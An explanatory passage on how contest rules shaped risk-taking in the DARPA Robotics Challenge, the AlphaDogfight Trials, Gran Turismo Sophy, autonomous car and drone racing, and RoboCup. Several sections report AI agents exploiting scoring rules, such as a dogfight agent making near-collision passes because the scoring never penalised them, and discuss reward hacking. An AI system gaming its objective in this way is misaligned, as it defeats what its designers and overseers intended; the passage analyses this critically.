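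IHMC gave the clearest example. Near the end of its first run, its robot was visibly wobbling on the stairs, and a red bar on the operators' screen showed that one foot was out of line with the step. The team wrote that it chose to ignore these signs to try to beat the clock. The operators then ordered the next step, and the robot fell. On the second day the foot was again out of line, but the operators repeated the step until the bar lined up, and the robot completed all eight tasks.

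This was a gamble in the sense used earlier, and probably not a foolish one. There was no time left for a reset, stopping would have earned nothing, and a fall could not take away points already scored. The main risk was damage to the robot before its second run, and Boston Dynamics was able to repair it. Haste may not fully explain the fall, because Atkeson and colleagues say an undetected software bug also contributed.

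Time pressure explains IHMC's other fall that day less well. An operator chose a bad foothold on the rough terrain, and the team partly blamed overconfidence, because the terrain was easier than expected. The team's software had once included a check to prevent such steps, but the operators had found it too conservative and switched it off.

CHIMP's practice records give a rough idea of how often operators made mistakes before the final. In the months leading up to it, the team recorded 298 attempts at individual tasks, of which 37 failed. Operators caused 22 of those failures, and in ten cases they made the robot fall or get stuck. Operator error was therefore the main cause of failure even in practice, when no prize was at stake, but the team was practising for the same one-hour limit and nobody ran the course without a clock for comparison.

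Caution can also cause problems. IHMC told Atkeson and colleagues that its robot walked faster and fell less often once its operators knew that a fall would not be disastrous. Its software beeped when the robot pushed too hard against something and stopped the arm if the force kept increasing, so the operators no longer had to check every movement three times.

Teams volunteered these self-reports after a very public event, and not every team took part, which weakens them as evidence. "Operator error" is also a loose label. IHMC pointed out that its fall on the terrain involved a person who chose a bad step, walking software that could not handle it, and a display that gave no warning. A team writing about its own failure can choose which of these to blame. The reports also don't measure how rushed anyone was. Atkeson and colleagues had a stake in the conclusions, since WPI-CMU came seventh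 and the finding about the top six concerns the teams that beat it. In a later version of the study, which appears in Spenko and colleagues, they call their observations anecdotal. The claim that operators made many of the serious mistakes seems well supported, because the practice records and the teams' own chapters are consistent with it. The evidence that time pressure caused them is weaker and depends heavily on IHMC's account of the stairs.

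### Robots built for the course

The contest affected how teams designed their robots. KAIST's engineers noticed in the trial round that wheels helped on the flat floors of the indoor tasks. For the final, they built a humanoid that could kneel and roll on wheels at its knees, then stand up to climb the stairs. Several other successful robots combined limbs with wheels or tracks.

In the rubble task, teams could earn one point by crossing either a field of tilted concrete blocks or a path strewn with loose pipes, timber and pieces of metal truss. Heavy robots turned out to be able to push through the debris, and the robots with wheels or tracks took that route, while every two-legged Atlas that got that far chose the blocks. WPI-CMU had tried shuffling through debris in practice, but the pieces jammed against the walls and each other.

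Atkeson and colleagues were surprised that robots with tracks or four legs avoided the rough ground, because engineers had originally recommended such designs over two-legged ones for that kind of terrain. NimbRo and RoboSimian also skipped the stairs and still scored seven points. Their scores are therefore poor evidence of how they would manage in a collapsed building. The organisers conceded that a harder debris field might have favoured the walking robots. But avoiding the rough ground does not prove that a robot couldn't cross it. CHIMP's team had redesigned its tracks for that task, then took the easier point when it was available.

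Teams could have exploited the course further by giving their robots bigger feet. The size of a robot's feet relative to the height of its centre of mass roughly determines how hard it is to tip over. The practical limit on foot size was the size of a concrete block, and Atkeson and colleagues wrote that no robot had feet that large. They thought the Atlas had small feet for a two-legged robot, but they had no measurements of the others.

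DARPA tried to make the robots more general by hiding the course until the teams arrived and changing the surprise task each day. Even so, KAIST ran into trouble because the drill bit was slightly longer than the one it had practised with, and WPI-CMU had to adjust settings that had long been stable on its replica of the course. This is close to overfitting to a leaderboard, with a home-made copy of the course in place of the public data.

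The rules had a less visible effect on autonomy, meaning how much a robot could do without its operators. DARPA wanted to encourage autonomy, so it interrupted the main data link for up to 30 seconds at a time during the indoor tasks. The interruptions became shorter and stopped after about 45 minutes, so that weaker teams could score some points. A very slow link stayed open throughout. CHIMP's team had written and tested software that let the robot navigate indoors by itself, but after learning about the slow link, the team decided an operator could do this more reliably. It had dropped the idea of autonomous driving early on for the same reason.

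Both decisions were sensible under the rules, and neither involved trickery. But they made CHIMP depend on a connection that a real disaster might cut. Atkeson and colleagues thought CHIMP could easily have stopped the car by itself when the link failed on the second day.

### Who picks up the robot

On the first day, people used a gantry to lift every fallen robot except CHIMP back onto its feet. IEEE Spectrum's *DRC Finals* observed that the rules allowed this but that it went against the spirit of the contest. Atkeson and colleagues argued that a robot is useless in a disaster if people have to rescue it. Among the teams that tried every task, they wrote, only CHIMP's and their own would have been useful, or perhaps even survived both days, and no robot in the contest could have coped with the Fukushima site. In the later version of their study, they proposed banning human rescue from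 future contests.

DARPA treated the falls more cheerfully, releasing a video of robots falling over titled "A celebration of risk", which drew 140,000 views in its first month. Atkeson and colleagues complained that it showed only failures and gave the public a one-sided impression of the event. Some coverage was harsh. Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust* (2015) said that the biggest news from the final seemed to be a series of clips of robots falling.

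There is a reasonable case for allowing resets. If a reset represents switching to a spare robot, responders with several robots might accept the ten-minute penalty. Banning resets would also have ended many runs at the first fall, and the organisers would have learned less about the later tasks. But a spare robot would not be free in a real emergency, and in the contest people carried the same robot back, which they could not have done if the building were radioactive. A team's points therefore show what its robot could do with a rescue crew nearby. For a team that used resets, they are much weaker evidence of whether the robot could finish a job alone.

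WPI-CMU and IHMC skipped most of the tasks in the rehearsal because DARPA did not allow safety ropes and the teams feared that a fall would wreck their robots. Some other teams with two-legged robots had banned the ropes early in development, believing that they made operators too cautious. Atkeson and colleagues thought that these teams might be right and that the field might need to test more aggressively. On that view, robots should fall during development, so long as they can stay up or get up again when they are on a mission.

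CHIMP's team decided early on to work on getting up after a fall instead of preventing one, before DARPA amended the rules to let crews help fallen robots. A stricter rule might have encouraged more teams to build robots that could get up on their own.

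## The AlphaDogfight Trials: aggressive tactics in simulated air combat

In the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA ran from 2019 to 2020, eight teams built AI agents that flew simulated F-16 fighters in close-range, one-on-one fights with guns only. Because the whole contest took place in a simulator, a team that lost an aircraft could start the next fight with a new one, whereas a fall in the Robotics Challenge could break an expensive robot. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the agency wanted to attract developers to Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme meant to build pilots' trust in AI.

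DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) wrote in *AlphaDogfight Trials* that the contest offered no prize money but that the competition itself strongly motivated the teams. They worked at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which ran the contest, so they had some reason to judge its format favourably. The teams also had an audience (the final has over 440,000 views on YouTube), and a good result could presumably help a firm win later defence work.

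### How the simulator scored a fight

No agent had to pull a trigger. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a cone two degrees wide in front of its nose, at a distance of 500 to 3,000 feet. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, a paper mostly by Lockheed Martin's team, give the damage per second at a distance of d feet:

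damage = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

The rate therefore rose from zero at 3,000 feet to its maximum at 500 feet, and was zero at any closer range. An agent won when its opponent ran out of health or flew below 1,000 feet. If neither happened within 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

An agent that flew too low lost only that fight. One of the four finalists crashed three times on the last day, according to the Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation. A win counted the same whether the agent finished with full health or almost none. Pope and colleagues do not say what happened if both aircraft ran out of health at the same time, but a mutual loss would leave the margin in kills unchanged. The rules they describe include no penalty for a collision or a near miss.

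The simulator gave each agent the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, with none of the errors that real sensors make.

### Heron's agent

Heron Systems, a company with about 30 employees, won the AlphaDogfight Trials. Ben Bell, one of its engineers, told viewers that Heron had used only reinforcement learning. According to Aviation Today, he said the agent adjusted the controls about 10 times a second, while most rivals seemed to adjust them about 50 times. The slower rate made the flying smoother, but it also meant the agent had to choose a path that would keep the opponent within one degree of its nose for the next few seconds.

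The Batch, an AI newsletter, reported that the agent had flown 4 billion dogfights, equivalent to about 12 years of experience. That many dogfights would last far longer than 12 years. The 4 billion probably refers to control decisions, which would take about 12.7 years at 10 a second. The rules did not allow agents to keep learning during the tournament.

At the start of a fight, Heron's agent turned straight towards its opponent, kept its gun on target as they closed, and veered away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity reported that the agent sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision. Against other agents, it recorded 213 kills and 16 losses, winning 93% of the fights that ended in a kill. In the knockout rounds, it beat Aurora Flight Sciences 17–2 and Lockheed Martin 16–4.

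Heron's agent then fought an Air National Guard F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course, and won 5–0. In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a Navy squadron commander counted 15 valid gun attacks by the agent and none by Banger. After four quick defeats, Banger tried hard evasive turns in the last fight and survived longer.

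The agent had the advantage of perfect information, while Banger had to follow the fight through a virtual-reality headset. But Banger could make turns at nine times the force of gravity without feeling them. Lockheed's agent also beat a weapons-course graduate 5–0, although it broke off head-on attacks earlier than Heron's did. Heron's extreme aggression was therefore probably not necessary to beat a human in this simulator.

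### Would a human pilot be allowed to do this?

Heron's opening attack would have broken the safety rules for American pilots in training. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI11-214* (2020), issued the month before the final, differs from the contest's rules on several points.

| | AlphaDogfight simulator | Air Force training rules |
|---|---|---|
| Head-on gun attack | does damage from 3,000 to 500 feet | must stop inside 9,000 feet |
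| Distance between aircraft | no stated minimum | normally at least 500 feet |
| Lowest altitude | 1,000 feet | 5,000 feet for unrestricted manoeuvring |

Every head-on shot that did damage in the contest was thus fired inside the range at which a pilot in training must stop attacking. The passes within 100 feet also broke the separation rule. The U.S. Navy has had similar rules since at least 1998, when *T-45A UJPT, ADV, & IUT ACMFP-01*, a manual for student pilots, prohibited head-on gun attacks and required a 500-foot bubble around each aircraft.

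The Navy commander explained that two aircraft pointing at each other to shoot have a high chance of colliding. Because pilots can't practise the attack, he added, most wouldn't think of using it in combat either. The 5–0 result therefore partly reflects a difference in training, since Heron's agent had practised under the contest's rules and Banger had spent a career flying under stricter ones.

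These rules apply to training, and Sandboxx News' *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT* pointed out that no such limits exist in an actual dogfight. Fighting at very short range is still dangerous, because a pilot may collide with the enemy aircraft or fly into the debris after destroying it.

### The missing price of a collision

The damage formula alone gives an agent a reason to continue a head-on pass to close range. If two aircraft approach at a steady speed, one that keeps its aim from 3,000 feet to 800 feet does about 77% as much damage as one that keeps its aim until 500 feet. The Navy commander estimated that a head-on pass leaves about three seconds for shooting. If those seconds cover the simulator's whole gun zone, the aircraft are about 0.6 seconds from meeting when they reach 500 feet. A human pilot would give up some damage to avoid getting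 that close, but Heron's agent had no reason to unless turning away helped it win.

Bell told Sandboxx News that the agent gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and to protecting itself, and would take a 51% chance of a kill. Suppose that a kill is worth 1, losing one's own aircraft costs L, and turning away leads to a draw worth 0. If the attack always destroys exactly one aircraft, it is worthwhile when the probability p of being the survivor satisfies

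p > L / (1 + L)

With equal weights, L is 1 and the threshold is 50%, which matches Bell's description. If dying is three times as bad for a pilot as a kill is good, the threshold rises to 75%.

Simulating collisions between the aircraft would not have been enough to change this. If L is the penalty for losing an aircraft, a collision that destroys both scores 1 − L. When L is 1, that is zero, the same as a draw. The organisers would have had to penalise losing an aircraft more than they rewarded destroying one, or penalise close passes separately, as developers of some racing agents do with collisions.

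The right value of L depends on what the agent is for. A cheap drone sent against an expensive crewed fighter might have an L of 0.25, and should attack whenever its chance of success is above 20%. Peter Singer, a writer on military robotics, told the Center for Public Integrity that AI pilots could be useful as sacrificial aircraft that draw fire away from humans. Heron's tactics might suit that job. They would be much less welcome in an aircraft flying beside crewed jets, or in one with a pilot on board, which is what ACE was working towards. Bell said Heron could make the agent more careful, but added that a tactic can frighten pilots and still be effective.

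Lockheed's training methods provide some evidence that the reward produced the tactic. Its agent switched between three separately trained policies. One was rewarded for getting behind the opponent. The other two were rewarded for pointing the nose at the opponent and for gun hits, with no credit for attacking from behind, and they learned to attack from every side, including head-on. However, these two also started their practice fights from positions where one aircraft could already shoot, so the reward may not be the only cause.

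In the final, Lockheed's agent scored 7% more shots than Heron's but did less damage with each because it shot from further away. Inside 800 feet, it tended to break off to prepare for the next pass, while Heron's continued to attack. In most fights, Lockheed's agent did not survive the first exchange. Heron's aircraft often finished with little health left, but there was no penalty for this. Pope and colleagues suspected that their agent was too patient because they had given the aircraft ten times the normal health in training, which made practice fights last longer. They suggested that it might make a better wingman where self-preservation matters, which is plausible, though as developers of the runner-up they had an interest in presenting it favorably.

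Nobody appears to have retrained Heron's agent with a penalty for close passes to see whether it would stop making them. Still, the scoring rule, Bell's explanation and Lockheed's experience all suggest that the agent flew so close because the scoring didn't penalize it. Heron's attack therefore belongs with the earlier example of the simulated car that shoves its rivals off the track.

### Artefacts of the simulation

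Colonel Dan Javorsek, the DARPA programme manager, raised a different concern when he told The Next Web that the agents might have gained their advantage from "some weird digital artifact" that nobody at DARPA had considered. He said there had been some peculiar behaviour in the fights. Winning through a simulator flaw that does not exist in the air would be reward hacking. Javorsek did not identify such a flaw, so his remark justifies further tests but does not show that the agents exploited one. He also told Fortune (2020) that pilots never trust results from simulation alone.

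Lockheed's team found that the same agent, given the same inputs, produced slightly different outputs on different graphics processors. The differences were only about a millionth, but they built up over 50 decisions a second and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team dealt with this by cutting the numbers to fewer decimal places. The organisers had also deliberately given agents perfect information, a more obvious artefact of the simulation. An agent that needs to aim within one degree may do much worse if it has to estimate where its opponent is.

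### From the simulator to the X-62A

In December 2022, ACE moved its agents into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force had modified for research. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reported that four developers flew agents on it, including Shield AI, which had bought Heron in 2021. A safety pilot was on board, and the opponents and weapons were simulated. The team had no major problems but saw some differences from the simulated results.

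Before the live dogfights, engineers added a limit to protect the aircraft's structure because the earlier simulations had lacked one. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE by then, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that the agents had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation, but without rules on how "not to break the airplane". An agent could therefore win with manoeuvres that would overload a real aircraft.

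The X-62A also had what its engineers call safety trips, which The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes as code that keeps the aircraft within an allowed range of flight conditions and helps it avoid the ground and other aircraft. Because the safety trips did not depend on what an agent had learned, engineers could change an agent and fly it again within hours, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

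In September 2023, the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. The team tested defensive manoeuvres first, then offensive ones, and then nose-to-nose passes in which the aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet. In the simulator, Heron's agent had sometimes come within 100 feet. An official said in a DARPA video that the tests did not violate the training rules. If so, and if the 2020 rule on head-on gun attacks still applied, the agents can't have used the attack that won the AlphaDogfight Trials.

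It is unclear how much of this restraint the agents had learned. The test plan, the safety trips and the pilots on board could each have kept the aircraft apart, although Hefron said the pilots never had to take control during the flights leading up to the dogfights. He declined to give the results of the dogfights because they were classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether the limits made the agents less successful.

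EpiSci, another AlphaDogfight entrant, later tested a pilot-training agent that flew a simulated Chinese fighter. An EpiSci executive told The Batch that the company had limited the agent to behaviour useful for teaching beginners, but that the agent could still respond to its human opponent's tactics and mistakes. This suggests that such limits need not make an agent passive, though it is the company's own assessment.

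In April 2026, the Air Force's HAVE HEAT programme tested an AI agent on the X-62A that intercepted another aircraft using live data from an infrared sensor instead of the simulator's perfect information. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reported 27 such intercepts over eight flights. A parallel programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, tested stronger safety rules to keep agents within limits set by the user, according to the U.S. Air Force's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. In August 2026, The Aviationist's *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* reported that the Air Force would next add a radar and a modern data link.

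## Autonomous racing: how collisions and overtaking are penalised

Human racing drivers risk a penalty if they cause a collision, so a driver who wants to win has a reason to pass cleanly. The AlphaDogfight contest did not penalise near misses, so its agents had no similar reason to avoid them. Sony penalised contact when it trained Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy), an AI agent that races in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo Sport, and also tested what happened without the penalty. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes the agent and its matches against some of the world's best players. GT Sophy was trained by reinforcement learning on 10 to 20 consoles, each running up to 20 cars at once.

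### The reward for GT Sophy

GT Sophy's reward was a weighted sum of the terms below. Sony's engineers set the weights by hand, and some terms applied only on certain tracks.

| Term | Effect on the reward |
|---|---|
| Progress | adds the distance covered along the track, but nothing while the car is off it |
| Leaving the track | subtracts more the longer the car is off and the faster it is going |
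| Hitting a wall | subtracts in proportion to contact time and the square of the speed |
| Sliding tyres | subtracts when the tyres slip away from the direction they point |
| Passing | adds ground gained on a nearby rival and subtracts ground lost to it |
| Any collision | subtracts a fixed amount, whoever caused it |
| Hitting a car from behind | subtracts more, rising with the square of the difference in speed |
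| Unsporting collision | subtracts a further fixed amount, on one very fast track only |

With the progress reward alone, the agent learned to follow a car that was quick enough rather than risk a crash by overtaking it. Sony therefore added the passing term, which covered rivals from 20 metres behind to 40 metres ahead. The term also subtracted lost ground, so the agent could not profit by dropping back and overtaking the same car repeatedly, which would have been the same kind of reward hacking as the simulated car that kept reversing through the first gate.

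Penalties do not necessarily make agents slower. In solo runs, agents trained without the penalty for leaving the track were slower than agents trained with it, and they left the track much more often.

### Why fault is hard to define

In Gran Turismo competitions, as in real racing, human stewards review incidents and decide who deserves a penalty. The game then forces the penalised car to slow to 100 km/h in certain zones. The stewards' rules are ambiguous. Stewards accept some accidental contact and consider the context, such as how the contact affected each driver's race. The only collision information GT Sophy received from the game was that two cars had touched.

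Sony's engineers tried to write rules that assigned blame for a collision based on the situation. As they refined these rules, stewards and test drivers found the resulting agents much too aggressive, probably because an agent has no incentive to avoid collisions that the rules excuse, even if a steward would object to them.

For the final races, Sony penalised the agent for every collision, whoever caused it, and added further penalties for the kinds that stewards would probably punish. At the Circuit de la Sarthe, home of the Le Mans 24-hour race, raising the flat penalty made the agent very timid, so Sony instead added the unsporting-collision term, a rough rule about fault. It applied if the agent hit a rival from behind or from the side on a straight, or if it had a collision in a bend that did not start with a rival hitting it from behind.

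Sony also trained versions of the agent without some or all of the collision penalties and raced them against copies of the final agent. They drove noticeably more aggressively as penalties were removed, and stewards and test drivers judged them much too unsportsmanlike. The game, track and training method stayed the same, which is strong evidence that the reward determined how roughly the agent drove. Its driving also depended on its opponents in training. An agent that practised only against the game's slower built-in drivers became too aggressive, while one that practised against aggressive opponents became less competitive.

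Self-play had a different weakness. An agent that has raced only against copies of itself is not prepared for a human who brakes for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would, so it runs into the back of the human's car and gets the penalty. Sony therefore trained GT Sophy against a mixture of older agents and built-in drivers.

### The two matches of 2021

In each of two matches in 2021, four copies of GT Sophy raced four leading Japanese players on three tracks, with double points at Sarthe. The humans won the first 86–70 on 2 July. GT Sophy had already beaten three other top players in solo time trials, so its weakness was racing alongside other cars. Sony then improved the training, enlarged the neural network, gave the agent a better mix of opponents, and made small changes to the rewards and to what the agent could observe. GT Sophy won the second match 104–52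 on 21 October. Sony made these changes together, so the scores do not show which mattered most.

The start at Sarthe was especially difficult because eight cars accelerated from a standstill into a tight chicane and usually bumped each other. Sony tried many versions of the reward to find a starting policy that its test drivers would accept and that didn't lose too many places. In October, GT Sophy used this policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one. One of its cars still collided with a human driver's car in the first chicane and fell to last place, but recovered to win.

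Stewards gave GT Sophy two penalties for excessive contact in that race, and gave the humans one penalty and two warnings, so training with collision penalties did not make it noticeably cleaner than its opponents. In a friendly rematch straight afterwards, GT Sophy used the starting policy throughout and got a similar result. One informal race is weak evidence, but it suggests that GT Sophy did not need the more competitive policy to win.

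### The Indy Autonomous Challenge

The Indy Autonomous Challenge is a contest for university teams with full-size driverless cars. According to IndyCar's *Indy Lights chassis selected for new 'Indy Autonomous Challenge'* (2019), it offered $1 million and was to end with a head-to-head race at the Indianapolis Motor Speedway in October 2021. But one entrant reported in *Competitive Driving of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) that the event had changed to solo driving and controlled overtaking between two vehicles.

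According to *er.autopilot 1.0* (2023), by a team from the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, the Indy Autonomous Challenge at Indianapolis was won by the team with the highest average speed over two consecutive laps. The rules counted the better of a team's semi-final and final scores, so a finalist could drive faster in the final without risking the score it already had. PoliMOVE, a team from Milan, hit the wall but kept third place because it had already set a time. The crash is consistent with this incentive, though it might have happened under any rule.

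The contest moved to Las Vegas in January 2022 and became a knockout between pairs of cars. Under Indy Autonomous Challenge's *Autonomous Challenge @ CES* rules, the cars take turns as defender and attacker at rising speeds until one or both cannot complete a pass. *Fast and Modular Autonomy Software for Autonomous Racing Vehicles* (2024) explains that officials send the defender a speed to hold, and the attacker has two laps to pass. The defender may move within its lane to make passing harder. After a successful pass, the attacker slows to a set speed and becomes the defender.

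Coloured flags tell each car which role it has. *HALO* (2025) reports that the attacker had to keep 30 metres of longitudinal separation from the other car. At 170 mph, the top passing speed in that first Las Vegas event, a car covers 30 metres in about 0.4 seconds.

Race control thus removes many of the decisions that lead to arguments about fault. The attacker knows how fast the defender will go and where passing is allowed, and neither car has to work out who is attacking. The main decision left to a team is when to stop. An organiser told i3 (2023), a consumer technology magazine, that the speed rises until "essentially one team gives up or crashes".

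Suppose a team's rival has just completed a pass, so the team will lose the match if it stops now. If staying in is worth $100,000, and the next attempt has a 60% chance of success and a 5% chance of a crash, trying is worthwhile unless a crash would cost more than $1.2 million. At a higher speed, where each chance might be 20%, the team should stop if a crash would cost more than $100,000. These invented figures show how repair costs can limit the speed. Raising the speed in steps also helps a team estimate the odds, because each pass provides information about the next.

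### The Abu Dhabi league

In the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL), several cars race at once without assigned roles. The organisers supply identical cars, the teams write the software, and nobody may intervene from the pits during an official session.

Eight teams competed for $2.25 million in the first A2RL season, in April 2024. *Head-to-Head autonomous racing at the limits of handling in the A2RL challenge* (Hoffmann, Sagmeister et al., 2026) is the account of the winning team, from the Technical University of Munich (TUM). The season included a time trial, an "attack-and-defend" contest between pairs of cars, and a four-car final. The car in front had the right to follow its own line until the car behind began to overtake. The car in front then had to leave the other enough room, if that room existed when the attempt started.

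TUM's car crashed in the attack-and-defend contest. Its software had predicted a single path for the opponent and planned to follow it through turns 6 and 7, but the opponent braked earlier than expected. TUM took a deliberate risk by attempting to overtake, but a bad prediction caused the crash. Sony had feared that self-play would lead to this kind of mistake, and TUM had also tested its software in simulation against copies of itself. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that such testing could lead to overfitting and proposed that teams share a simulator.

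Whether a rule about sharing the track works also depends on the other team's software. *Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (2025) modelled two racing cars with a rule that limits blocking. The attacking car got past only if both cars' software accounted for the rule. Otherwise, either the attacker's software treated passing as impossible and stayed behind, or the defender kept blocking, depending on which car's software lacked the rule.

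Before the final, TUM simulated many overtaking situations with different settings to avoid another crash. Technical trouble in the time trial had left it third on the grid, so it had to pass two cars to win. Its software modelled how grip changed with tyre temperature, which let it drive faster than its rivals on cold tyres. It took the lead on the inside of turn 5. The team won largely because it estimated the car's limits better, rather than by accepting a higher chance of exceeding them.

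*(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026) reports that the 2024 season lacked the wheel-to-wheel racing people expect from motor sport, but that teams later made high-risk overtakes. Better software is a more likely explanation for the change than prize money, because the 2025 pool was $2.25 million (*Abu Dhabi hosts world's first six car autonomous grand final*), the same as in 2024.

Before the 2025 final, the league held four simulated races. The organisers praised teams for finding gaps in the rules, and mentioned cut corners and collisions, in their press release, *Thrilling finish to A2RL SIM-Sprint as teams gear up* (Automobile Magazine, 2025). The rules went through five versions in four races. By the last race, stewards were investigating incidents live and penalising collisions, and a clash between TUM and another team, Kinetiz, led to official protests. Looking for gaps counts as designing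 to the rules, but the organisers did not describe each incident, so it is unclear how many collisions were deliberate.

Six real cars raced in the final on 15 November 2025. Motor283's *A2RL season two finale in Abu Dhabi shows fast AI progress* reports that Unimore, the team from Modena and Reggio Emilia, took the lead with a pass at over 200 km/h. Constructor's car then stopped suddenly in a corner. Unimore brushed it while trying to avoid it and had to retire. Kinetiz later spun, and TUM won again.

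### One car's risk settings

*Mission Performance* (Lambertini, Pini and colleagues, 2026) lists Unimore's settings for the first 11 laps of that final, an unusually direct record of how close to its limits a team let its car go. For each part of the track, the software limited how much of the tyres' estimated grip the car could use, then compared the car's behaviour with fixed thresholds, such as a 1-metre deviation from the planned path. If the car stayed below 90% of a threshold, the software usually raised the limit by one step for the next lap. If the car exceeded the threshold, the software generally lowered the limit by half of the last step.

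A second setting, n, controlled how hard the car could accelerate or brake while turning. When a car uses half its cornering grip, n = 1 allows half of its maximum acceleration and n = 2 allows about 87%. The table shows selected laps, with the settings for turns 6 and 7.

| Lap | Cornering grip allowed | n for acceleration | Front tyres | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.2 | 54.0°C | 61.58 s |
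| 3 | 97% | 1.6 | 61.5°C | 59.68 s |
| 5 | 100% | 2.0 | 72.2°C | 58.78 s |
| 6 | 100% | 2.0 | 75.8°C | 61.08 s |
| 8 | 100% | 1.9 | 81.2°C | 58.94 s |
| 11 | 100% | 1.81 | 84.0°C | 59.09 s |

Unimore's car gained 2.8 seconds between laps 1 and 5, but its tyres were warming up too, so the settings were not the only cause. On lap 6, it lost time while lapping another car, and the car behind closed to within 15 metres. The league's rules then required Unimore to leave the racing line and give at least 3.5 metres of room on the overtaking side. There the front tyres slid enough to cross a threshold, and the software drove those turns more cautiously. The slower pace kept the other car within 15 metres, so Unimore had to keep yielding for four more laps.

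The safety rule and the safety software thus together slowed the car more than either was meant to. Lambertini and colleagues want a later version to ignore data from such manoeuvres. They also found the thresholds too loose in one test on old tyres, where the car kept oversteering for three laps (its rear tyres slid).

The thresholds concerned the car's movement and tyres, and none depended on its race position. As with Stanley in the 2005 desert race, the team had decided before the start how much risk to take.

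### The crash at Imola

The league's first race outside Abu Dhabi was at Imola in Italy on 5 September 2026. Five cars started the event. EVs & Beyond's *Five cars, no drivers* reports that TUM dropped out on the formation lap. Unimore was leading when its car stopped abruptly, and PoliMOVE, which had stayed close behind from the start, ran into the back of it. Kinetiz took the lead and won ahead of Constructor, the only other finisher.

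Martins (2026), in *Corrida autónoma A2RL em Imola termina com apenas 2 carros*, attributes TUM's withdrawal to a rear brake fault. Unimore's car had lost data from its radar and its lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and had begun a safety stop. PoliMOVE's car, about 1.5 seconds behind, detected the obstacle and started to swerve but could not avoid it.

The failures of TUM's brake and Unimore's sensors were purely technical. PoliMOVE's distance from the car in front is harder to classify, because the race rewarded following closely, which a car must do before it can pass. If two cars are travelling at the same speed and brake equally hard, the second can avoid a collision by starting to brake within the time gap between them. In principle, 1.5 seconds should be enough for a computer to do this. PoliMOVE's car may have been going faster than Unimore's, had less grip to spare in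 the bend, or taken too long to recognise that Unimore was stopping. A larger gap would have helped in each case.

Always blaming the car behind would overlook much of what went wrong. An emergency stop is sensible for a car alone on a track but dangerous with another car a second behind. Constructor's sudden stop had already ended Unimore's race the year before. Penalising only the follower would encourage longer gaps but give the leader no reason to stop more safely. The leader already has a strong reason to avoid losing its sensors, because stopping would lose it the race.

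Repair costs seem to restrain teams more clearly in testing. TUM first pushed its car in slow corners and corners with plenty of run-off, because an accident puts extra stress on every component and uses up track time. But a slow test lap can also be a tactic. TUM's *Triumph in Abu Dhabi* says its team was not eager to show everything its car could do during the first test days.

Race control imposes much of the restraint on cars during a race. After an incident, a yellow flag limits every car to 80 km/h, and the software must obey it. The limit can prevent another accident, but it comes too late if a car stops with another only one second behind it.

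### Drones, where a crash is cheap

A racing drone carries nobody and costs far less to replace than a full-size racing car. If repair bills were the main restraint on risk, drone teams should take more risks than car teams. *Autonomous Drone Racing* (2023), a survey of the field, found that researchers had focused on showing superhuman speed in controlled conditions and put less emphasis on risk and safety. The low cost of crashes may be one reason, but a young field might have the same priorities anyway.

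*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) describes a drone policy trained for ten minutes by reinforcement learning in simulation, where the only penalty for a crash is a loss of reward. In time trials in Zurich in June 2022, it beat three champion human pilots. Its lap times varied less than theirs, so its speed didn't depend on a few lucky laps. However, cameras around the arena measured its position almost perfectly, and it reacted faster than the pilots could.

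In *On Your Own* (2025), an autonomous drone was 1.27% faster per lap on average than a champion pilot on a track with measuring equipment, but 3.65% slower than the fastest human on a track without it. Comparing a drone's results with a human's is therefore weak evidence of how willing each is to take risks, unless both have similar information.

The drone survey also describes a learned policy with an adjustable thrust limit, which lets it race at different speeds and levels of risk. A team could raise the limit when it was behind and lower it when it was ahead. Researchers could also fly the same drone many times at each setting, recording lap times and crashes, to measure how much the risk of crashing rises with speed.

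## RoboCup: how the rules changed as teams adapted to them

The Abu Dhabi league rewrote its racing rules several times within a single series of simulated races, whereas RoboCup normally revises its rules between yearly tournaments. RoboCup held its first robot soccer matches in 1997. Its founders set the goal of having a team of autonomous humanoid robots beat the latest World Cup winners under official FIFA rules by the middle of the century. Robots are still far from that, so each RoboCup league plays a simplified game.

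| League | Players | Recent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Small Size | wheeled robots up to 18 cm wide, tracked by shared cameras | last international contest in 2027 |
| Middle Size | larger wheeled robots that carry their own sensors | last international contest in 2027 |
| Simulation | software players, including simulated humanoids in the 3D version | last international contest in 2027 |
| Standard Platform | identical NAO humanoids, which teams may not modify | merged with the Humanoid League for 2026 |
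| Humanoid | two-legged robots that teams build or buy | merged with Standard Platform for 2026 |

A technical committee maintains each league's rules. In the RoboCup Small Size League, the leaders of the previous year's teams elect all the members of this committee, while RoboCup's trustees elect a separate executive committee to look after long-term goals. The team leaders therefore know the current tactics well, but they also compete against each other.

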